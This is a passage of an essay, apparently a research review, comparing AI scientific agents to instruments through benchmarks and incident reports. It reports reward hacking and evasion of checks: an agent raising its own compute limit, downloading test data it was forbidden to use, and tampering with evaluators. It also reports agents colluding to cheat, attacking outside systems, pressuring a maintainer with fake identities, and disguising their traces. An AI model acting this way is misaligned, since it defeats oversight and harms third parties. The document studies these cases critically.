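| Claude's enzyme search | People, in loose terms | Partly open: a pattern beside the enzyme gene | The agents, until laboratory work began | The agents, then people | Nothing by itself |
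| OpenAI's mathematics | People for the famous problems; unclear for some others | People: a proof | The model, within each attempt | Mathematicians, with Lean checking steps | Nothing by itself |

None of these systems acts on the world by itself, so physical effects can't be what makes them different in kind from instruments. The strongest evidence for a difference is in the middle columns, which show that every system chose some steps that nobody had listed beforehand, and that three offered a first interpretation of data. But the systems were working on problems that people had usually picked because they expected an answer to be useful, publishable or impressive.

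### Successes, authors and missing helpers

People tend to publish the cases that worked. OpenAI's October release is better than most in this respect, because the company said how many problems it had posed. If each family answered one problem, which may not be so, the model produced something worth publishing for about one in eleven. A success rate of one in a thousand can produce an equally impressive list. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. After the company announced ten earlier results, Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

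Developers also often write the reports on their own systems, and they have something to gain. Shares in gene-editing companies fell after Anthropic's announcement, which suggests how much money can depend on one preliminary finding. Outside raters don't fully solve this problem. Aizad Kamal, the first author on the mouse study that Kosmos reproduced, is also an author of the Kosmos paper. That doesn't make the comparison wrong, but a reader might want an independent one.

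Outsiders have corrected several claims about novelty or proof. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

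Human help is easy to leave out of such accounts, though OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions that people prepared the manuscripts with the model, and the company says that someone edited the October paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability. Few developers record who dropped an unpromising line of work, reworded a prompt after a bad run, or decided which results to announce. Anthropic's scientists didn't publish their exact prompts either.

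An account can also leave out some of the model's contribution. Meta says that its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians with six papers that solve five open problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The mathematicians are co-authors, and the model is treated as a tool they used through an ordinary chat window. A company that wanted to advertise a discovery by AI might have described similar work differently. Measuring how much such a system can do without help requires a test with a fixed budget, outside judges and a count of the failures.

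## Controlled tests of AI agents doing research

In a controlled test, the testers choose the tasks and limits in advance and record any help that people give. People still have to write the tasks and judge the answers, but readers know how people contributed. A controlled test is therefore better evidence of autonomy than a success story, even when the success is more impressive.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that announcements of mathematical results often leave out failures, human help and cost. They add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

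An accepted paper is weak evidence too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a poor paper has a one in ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to report the rejections.

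Tests also differ in how much of the research they leave to the system. Ruairidh Battleday and Samuel Gershman, in *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024), divide research into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". The easy problem is solving a problem that scientists have already specified, which may still be extremely difficult. The hard problem is coming up with the problem to solve. They argue that this requires continually revising one's concepts, without clear rules for what counts as an improvement.

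### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

In August 2026, Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Paul Erdős listed 652 as unsolved. They vary greatly in difficulty, so Bloom picked 68 for a benchmark (a standard test), choosing only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, runs the benchmark on new models.

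Each problem is a statement in Lean, and the system has to prove either the statement or its negation. Bloom reviewed the statements that an AI had translated into Lean, though Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that errors may remain. The system works without human guidance or internet access, but it has a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt at each problem, and the attempt ends when it finds a proof, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours.

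A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also report further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to the setup. These raised the total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
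| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. The extra money and attempts helped with only a few problems. Astra tried 56 of the others two to five times each and solved none.

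Problem 1 concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. Both 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 qualify, but the second set has a smaller largest number. Repeated doubling from 1 gives a set whose largest number is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, a question that dates back to 1931. Astra disproved this by showing that, however small the fraction, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

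Astra first did this during the benchmark run, but the result doesn't count towards its score. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. This gave every attempt a larger budget than planned. Adamczewski and Bloom later counted only solutions that had actually cost $300 or less, and this one had cost $405. The score of 3% therefore depends partly on their choice of limit.

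It may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a system can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from manuscripts OpenAI released in October, which don't show how the model behind them would have scored under Epoch AI's rules. The two solutions from the benchmark run are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone than the full 17, which are good evidence of what people and AI can produce between them.

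This is a test of the easy problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that it measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. A long proof does involve some finding, though. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A system that proves an open conjecture may also have to come up with lemmas, but their purpose is always to help prove that conjecture.

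### Hidden laws in invented worlds

Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, tested the common argument that a language model can only rearrange rules it learned in training, however many instruments it has. They did this for ARIA, a British research funding agency. They built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five laws that don't hold on Earth and three to six simulated instruments. They keep the laws secret so that future models can't learn them in training.

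Their AI scientist, Albert, uses a language model in several roles:

1. The Explorer takes some first readings.
2. The Theorist reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each.
3. The Director picks the most useful one to test, or decides that the theory is complete and submits it.
4. The Technician runs the experiment on the instruments and may not change the plan.
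5. If the log is getting too long for the model to read, the Chronicler condenses it. The process then repeats from step 2, for up to 24 hours.

The system works in a closed loop, within which it sets its own smaller questions. Because the roles are separate, people can often tell whether a failure came from a bad hypothesis, a poorly chosen experiment or bad execution.

Newer models did much better than older ones. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, where Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Each of the other worlds had laws that no model found, and neither of these two models found more than three of the five laws in any of them.

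These figures are generous in two ways. They come from the best of three runs, so a law that a model finds in a third of its runs has about a 70% chance of turning up in at least one of them. The scoring also ignores false laws. A model that submits three true laws and two false ones scores the same as a model that submits only the true ones, although a scientist who published two false laws would waste a lot of other people's time. (The scoring is strict about partly correct laws, which earn nothing.)

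Still, the models did find laws that contradict what they had learned about the real world, which is evidence against the argument that they can only repeat known rules. A defender of that argument could reply that a strange law may consist of familiar parts. If heavy objects fell more slowly in one of the worlds, for example, the law would be new but would still use the ideas of weight and speed. Rowstron and Chadha leave open whether a model could invent a new category. They also worry that the worlds might suit models because models helped to build them.

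Albert had to work out what was going on in each world, which is a more open task than proving a given statement. But it knew there were laws to find, whereas a scientist with a puzzling reading doesn't know whether the cause is an undiscovered law or a dirty electrode.

Rowstron and Chadha also asked Albert to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients from noisy measurements, with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. In some runs it could write its own programs, and in others it could keep notes on strategy from earlier runs. Neither ability reliably improved the score. When Gemini 3.1 could write programs, it found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

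### Unpublished questions and the people who asked them

Checking an agent's work with Lean or against a list of hidden laws is only possible when the task has a definite answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions without one. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the paper's answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

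They did this with two papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data, as might happen when a hospital starts using another hospital's model. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. During the runs, people fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no advice on the research.

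The agents did all the engineering, though nine of the eleven colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, but the papers' authors rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The two reviewers mainly criticised the agents' judgement. The agent on the persona question tested only a few traits, which it seemed to have picked by hand. The agent on the other question tried six ways of detecting a change from signals inside the model, found that none worked well, and argued that no such detector could exist. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read.

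Both agents gave up on their better ideas too early. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early approaches, but the agents rejected them after small, weak experiments. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left.

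The agents also had an AI reviewer, which raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. However, the AI reviewer may not have been a good judge. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

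Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. The agents gave up attractive claims when their own tests contradicted them, and they reported negative findings, as scientists should. But they also drew broad conclusions from small tests.

To check whether the problem was specific to one model or its software, the team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different setup. This agent used a real dataset of the right kind, which was an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose. It didn't make a novel contribution either.

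Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Some leading members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people, which they disclose. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed. No human team worked under the same six-day limit, so the test shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper but not how far they fell short of people given the same time.

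This test comes closest of these to the hard problem. People set the overall question, much as they do at Level 4 on King's scale, but the agents had to decide what would count as an answer, which data would be a fair test and what to do when their first ideas failed. The agents made these decisions badly, and making them amounts to finding smaller problems inside a larger one.

### The same system with and without a scientist

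If judgement is what the agents lack, adding a person's judgement should help. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) compare the same system with and without that help. In each round, DiscoveryAgent takes one hypothesis, searches the literature, writes and runs code, and adds the findings to a record. In steered mode, a scientist then chooses, edits or replaces the next hypothesis, while in autonomous mode the system uses its own.

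The task was to predict how small changes to a protein affect what it does, for 217 sets of laboratory measurements. The score was the rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the variants in the same order as the measurements did and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With n variants it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a variant's predicted and measured places in the order. If a model ranks four variants correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

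The steered version had a median score of 0.551 and the autonomous version 0.531. They ranked second and third out of 113 methods, and the steered version did better on 134 of the 217 sets. The scientist, a specialist in protein modelling, had directed it to learn from the measured effects of mutations, whereas the autonomous version mostly combined the scores of existing prediction programs.

A statistical test across 217 sets of measurements found the difference between the two finished models too consistent to be chance, but each model came from a single run, one steered and one autonomous. Showing that steering usually leads to a better model would take many runs with different scientists. An ordinary coding agent that kept working towards a fixed goal also scored 0.530, so the autonomous version's more elaborate design added almost nothing on this task.

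On another task, sorting variable stars into seven classes, the autonomous version averaged 86.2% accuracy across the classes. A program that used features designed by astronomers averaged 83.6%. So when people have specified the task and how it is scored, the system can do well alone, and a scientist's help may add little. Both tasks are versions of the easy problem, so they don't include the kind of decision that the agents failed at in the shadow evaluations.

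In an earlier version of the autonomous protein run, the system downloaded the test data after the researchers had told it not to, which would have made the score nearly worthless. The researchers found this with an audit agent, a separate program that searches the full record of a run. They then restarted the run from an earlier point with tighter controls. They excluded Kosmos from the protein comparison because it too had retrieved answers from the internet.

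Queen and colleagues also put deliberate errors into a paper about a run and asked eight people to find them. The four with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and the code. The experiment was tiny and conducted by the system's own developers, but it suggests that access to the code isn't enough for people to check such work in an hour.

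### Twelve models with similar ideas

A scientist who doesn't like one model's hypotheses can ask another. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. Each model answered ten times per paper. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 for a perfect match.

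Answers from different companies' models were only slightly less similar than answers from the same model. The average similarity was 0.64 across companies and 0.72 within the same model on the materials papers, and 0.69 and 0.76 on the biology papers.

They also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. For two hypotheses with similarity s, it is

e^H, where H = −p ln p − q ln q, p = (1 + s)/2 and q = (1 − s)/2

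Two identical hypotheses count as 1 distinct idea, and two unrelated ones count as 2. Given the similarities for the materials papers, two hypotheses from one model count as 1.5 distinct ideas, and two from different companies' models count as 1.6. Bisht and colleagues found that ten hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9 distinct ideas on the materials papers, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. On the biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

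Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because every answer about a paper on batteries will mention batteries. Two hypotheses may also score as nearly the same on this kind of measure when one predicts an increase and the other a decrease. Comparing models with each other doesn't show whether ten scientists who had read the same paper would differ more.

If the result holds up, the agents have a disadvantage that instruments don't. Regnault wanted thermometers of the same type to agree. But people ask for several hypotheses because the first may be wrong, and the others are less useful if they all overlook the same thing.

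### Whether the change is qualitative

Bisht and colleagues argue that bigger models and better software around them won't produce an autonomous scientist. They give four reasons:

- People choose the problems, and the use of AI draws them towards problems that are easy to measure.
- Models learn from published papers, which leave out failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge of laboratory work.
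- Companies train models to give answers that human raters prefer, which favours familiar ideas.
- Most tests mark single answers, so they don't reward a system for changing its mind after an experiment.

They limit the argument to natural science. In mathematics, a checker can show within seconds that a system is wrong, whereas an attempt to make a new battery material may take months and give an ambiguous result. They accept that current systems are useful to people as "co-scientists".

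In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) call the change from earlier instruments to AI systems "qualitative rather than incremental". They argue that earlier instruments extended what people could perceive or calculate, while AI systems are beginning to propose models, criticise them and revise their assumptions. Their example is Denario, a group of language-model agents that some of the researchers helped to build. In one demonstration, Denario identified the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of "ghosts", unphysical states that would make a theory unstable.

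The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither claims that current systems can solve the hard problem. Jimenez and colleagues say of AI scientists that "we are not yet there", and they expect people to keep framing the questions and recognising which results matter. Jedlička goes further and claims that the human role can already shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. That fairly describes Astra's work on the Erdős problems. People also did little more than that in the shadow evaluations, but the research failed.

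In those evaluations, agents also received good criticism but didn't improve their research much in response. This counts against the expectation of Jimenez and colleagues that agents in a group will criticise one another's proposals until they improve. Bisht and colleagues cite a larger study by Ríos-García and colleagues with similar results. In more than 25,000 runs, agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases, and revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%.

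If a qualitative change means that machines now propose and test hypotheses, it came before language models, because Adam did both with yeast. Language models can do this in many more fields, without anyone writing out the possible hypotheses first. That is a large difference, but it is a difference in how widely machines can do what Adam already did.

The tests don't fully support Bisht and colleagues either. If learning from published papers prevented models from accepting anything that contradicts them, Albert shouldn't have found laws that are false on Earth. Bisht and colleagues also argue that better software around the model won't be enough, citing Ríos-García and colleagues' finding that the choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the software for only 1.5%. Albert's results with programming and memory are consistent with that argument. But if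 the choice of model matters that much, better models might help a good deal. In the shadow evaluations, more reasoning by the same model improved the literature reviews and the writing, though the agents kept making the same errors of judgement.

Nobody in these tests let a system choose its own field or topic and then waited to see whether it had chosen well. Finding out might take years, because it depends on whether other scientists take up the question or ignore it. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register where AI scientists must record every hypothesis before testing it. The register would show how many ideas failed for each one that a company announced and, in time, whether the systems had picked any questions worth asking.

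## Observed cases of AI systems doing what nobody asked

DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data that its developers had told it to leave alone. This was neither an error nor an artefact, the two familiar ways in which instruments mislead people.

An error is a wrong reading. If a thermometer's scale slips by two degrees, it gives 39 °C for a patient at 37 °C. An artefact is a reading that the device itself brings about. Suppose someone puts a thermometer at 20 °C into a thimble holding 5 grams of water at 40 °C, and the thermometer takes as much heat to warm as 1 gram of water. Both settle at (5 × 40 + 1 × 20)/6, or 36.7 °C. That reading is correct, but the thermometer has cooled the water.

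People gave DiscoveryAgent the goal of getting a high score, and it pursued that goal with a step they hadn't intended. In such a case, every calculation may be correct, so checking them may not reveal the problem.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Bird and Layzell (2002) that falls between an artefact and an unintended means. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies designs at random and keeps the ones that score best, to look for a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They left out the capacitors that normally set the rhythm. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but its signal turned out to fluctuate rapidly. It had become a radio receiver and was amplifying waves from computers in the laboratory. The scoring program sampled the signal for only two thousandths of a second, too briefly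 to detect the fluctuation. The apparent steadiness was an artefact of this short sample, but the radio was also an unintended means of scoring well, which the algorithm found without any concept of a radio.

### The AI Scientist and its two-hour limit

The AI Scientist is a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the universities of Oxford and British Columbia. It writes papers about machine learning, at a cost of about $15 each according to *The AI Scientist* (2024), which introduced it. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe four phases in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*:

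1. People name a field. The system builds up a list of ideas with a plan for testing each, and drops those that are too close to existing papers.
2. It writes code for the experiments and runs it. In the more open-ended version it starts from nothing, tries many variants of the code and continues from the best.
3. It fills in a blank conference template section by section and searches for papers to cite.
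4. An automated reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

The team checked the automated reviewer against real conference decisions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66% for papers from 2025, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. But the automated reviewer was more lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those that the conference had accepted, while the figures for the human reviewers were 17% and 52%. This leniency makes it a weak filter for a system that once wrote hundreds of papers in a week.

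In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 submissions but not which ones. One paper received two "weak accept" scores and one "accept". The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

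The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three papers of ordinary quality would have had about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³). People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they didn't edit them. The team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. *Nature* published the study in March 2026 (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

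The best-known episode dates from the 2024 version. The developers let the system edit and run its own code, with a limit of two hours per run. When one experiment hit the limit, the system changed the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it added an instruction that made the script start itself again and again until it crashed. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts were easy to spot and fix.

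Four hours of computing can give sound results, and a reader of the finished paper would have no reason to suspect anything. But the system overrode someone's decision about how much computing to allow. The limit was also a number in code that the system could edit, next to other numbers that the developers wanted it to change. The edit alone doesn't show whether the model treated that number differently from the rest.

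### Twenty-six stories and no rate

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 such stories. They appealed on social media and through colleagues, and wrote directly to researchers they thought might have one. The appeal asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They count 16 of the stories as new and took the other 10 from interviews, papers and other public sources. Two of the collectors, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, also helped build the AI Scientist.

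The 26 stories in this collection can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many experiments could have produced a surprise, including those where none did. The rate would be about one in 400 if there were 10,000 such experiments, but about one in 400,000 if there were ten million. The true rate could also be higher than any such estimate, because the collection can't include surprises that nobody noticed, and developers have little reason to look further when a system scores well.

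The stories can still show how a surprise came about. In one, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas, or plasma, in place. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a higher score. The controller amazed the physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds. It did this partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team never to use it again. The team successfully retrained the controller without those coils.

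The other case is the origin of Mario Krenn's new way of entangling photons. In 2014 he gave a program a list of optical parts, including two crystals that each emit a pair of photons. Each pair could have three matching states, like two photons that are both red, both green or both blue, so Krenn assumed that the two pairs together could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later the program had found a design with 10. It had arranged the paths so that photons from the two crystals couldn't be told apart, and the choice of crystal became an extra property to entangle. A physicist had used a similar trick in the early 1990s, but Krenn didn't know of it, and he says that none of his paper's co-authors invented its central idea.

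Both programs did something that people had ruled out without saying so. Krenn had ruled it out because of a belief about physics, which the program's result showed to be false. The tokamak engineers simply didn't want to break their machine, and no result could prove them wrong about that. Neither program had any information about which sort of assumption it was violating, so whether a step like this is called a discovery or a fault may depend more on the people involved than on the program.

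FunSearch, which found the bin-packing rule, produced both new mathematics and programs that corrupted their own evaluation. One of its developers told Dharna and colleagues that its programs sometimes tampered with the stored correct answer that the evaluator compared their output with.

### Agents that reached other people's systems

In July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability acted on computers and people outside the organisations testing them. These were language-model agents, like the newest AI scientists, though they were not doing science.

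The larger incident happened at OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, investigated it with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and hundreds used the attack to obtain data.

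An agent started the message board after concluding that its task had no legitimate solution. In their written reasoning, the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. They had misread a paper about the test and wrongly expected the program to fail them for obvious cheating.

This was a research project of a sort, in which the agents had a question, ran trials, shared the results and kept going for days. Nobody had given them the question, so on the first of the five points of comparison they are further from an instrument than Adam, whose designers chose orphan enzymes for it to study. They were also more persistent than the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested on unpublished research questions. Those agents dropped their better ideas within hours.

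More than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained output that agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators saw were obvious trials, and they found no agent that had managed to alter the original transcripts. But if one ever did, it would undermine the detailed records that Mo wants people to rely on.

For the investigation, three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of the report as beSpacific (2026) reposted it. They didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how far the intrusion went. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report criticised OpenAI for restricting access and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

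The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident, with better figures. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
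| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of their sandboxes (sealed-off parts of a computer).

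The measured rates, 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, come from a single challenge under unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within the rules. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. One agent's behaviour therefore made similar behaviour by later agents more likely.

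### A thermostat beside a draughty door

All of these cases can be read as malfunctions of badly specified tools, for which the people who made or used them are responsible. Mo's observation that an agent's goals come from whoever prompts it supports this reading. They can also be read as cases in which a system pursued a goal by means nobody had asked for, which a thermometer never does. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such cases "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*), and the term fits both readings. A genie in a folk tale grants the exact words of a wish, so the wisher is to blame for the wording, but the genie still has to work out how to grant it.

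A thermostat with a misplaced sensor is a useful test for both readings. Suppose someone sets it to 20 °C and mounts the sensor beside a draughty door, where the air is always 5 degrees colder than the rest of the room. The heater runs until the sensor reaches 20 °C, by which time the room is at 25 °C, a temperature nobody asked for. Yet the sensor is accurate, the switch works and the thermostat does what its maker designed it to do, so the person who put the sensor there is at fault.

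The first reading explains the thermostat completely and the tokamak nearly as well, since the tokamak problem went away once the engineers added a constraint they had left out. The reading explains only part of AISI's incident. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and some of its prompts were wrong, but some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The reading doesn't fit DiscoveryAgent at all, because its developers had forbidden the download.

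A defender of the view that these systems are instruments could answer that a tool that ignores an instruction is badly built rather than badly specified, like a thermostat with a sticking switch. This keeps responsibility with people, which seems right. But it does little to show what sort of thing the tool is, since a dog's owner is also responsible if the dog bites someone, and a dog isn't an instrument.

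The thermostat is also a problem for the second reading. It produces unwanted outcomes as well as physical consequences, so neither separates AI systems from simple devices. But it always uses the same means. If someone hangs a thick coat over the radiator, the thermostat keeps the heater on. To resemble the AI Scientist, it would have to get its sensor to 20 °C in a way its designer had never considered, such as holding a candle under it.

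The thermostat lacks search, a process that generates many possible steps and keeps those that serve the goal. The evolutionary algorithm that produced the radio did search, so search requires neither language nor understanding. Language-model agents search differently. The algorithm had to build and score one circuit after another, whereas the agents at OpenAI wrote out possible ways around an obstacle and found a general-purpose cheat within hours.

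### When the thing under test responds to the test

Search also affects calibration. Checking a mercury thermometer in melting ice is a good guide to how it will perform later, because mercury expands the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. King makes a related point about experiments, that "nature is honest", meaning that it may be hard to understand but isn't trying to deceive the scientist. Yeast still isn't trying to deceive anyone when an AI scientist does the experiment, but people learn about the yeast through the AI scientist, which might be.

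Dharna and colleagues retell a 2001 case in which Wilke and colleagues were studying mutation in small self-copying programs. The researchers wanted to remove any mutation that sped up copying, so they tested each mutant separately and discarded the fast ones. Copying sped up anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test.

Volkswagen's diesel cars did much the same in emissions tests until 2015, but engineers had written the software for that purpose. Wilke's programs came to play dead without anyone writing that behaviour into them, because selection favoured whatever passed the test. Someone who relies on such a system needs evidence from its ordinary use as well as from tests, whereas tests are enough for a nurse using a thermometer.

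### What the agents knew

Wilke's programs were too simple to intend anything, so behaviour that looks like evasion doesn't establish intention. Language-model agents provide more evidence about intention. One agent declined to join the attack on Hugging Face and called the activity malicious, according to a passage that a reader quotes on LessWrong. In AISI's most serious case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. Unlike the radio circuit's behaviour, what these agents did depended in some way on how people would judge it.

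It's still hard to infer a motive from this behavior. Greenblatt and the other investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may not match what produced their actions. Judging by that reasoning, agents rarely aimed to deceive people, and most of the trickery was aimed at the scoring program. AISI can't say when its agents recognized that they were dealing with real people rather than characters in an exercise. If an agent believes the people are characters, it doesn't intend to harm anyone real, even if its actions do.

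METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and one for what it did to avoid detection. Investigators can settle much of the second from logs, but deciding whether an agent acted knowingly requires a judgement about the agent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants companies to investigate which "motives" lay behind the worst incidents and how training produced them.

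Testers could help answer this by rerunning the task with one change that would matter to a person, such as telling the agent that the software's maintainer is real or that an honest failure will count as a good result. If the agent then stops, its earlier behaviour depended on what it had or hadn't been told. If it carries on and hides its tracks more carefully, a faulty prompt is a much less likely explanation. Enough such experiments would settle whether the agent acted intentionally for someone who thinks intention is just a pattern of this kind, but someone who thinks it also requires awareness would still want to know whether the agent was aware of anything.
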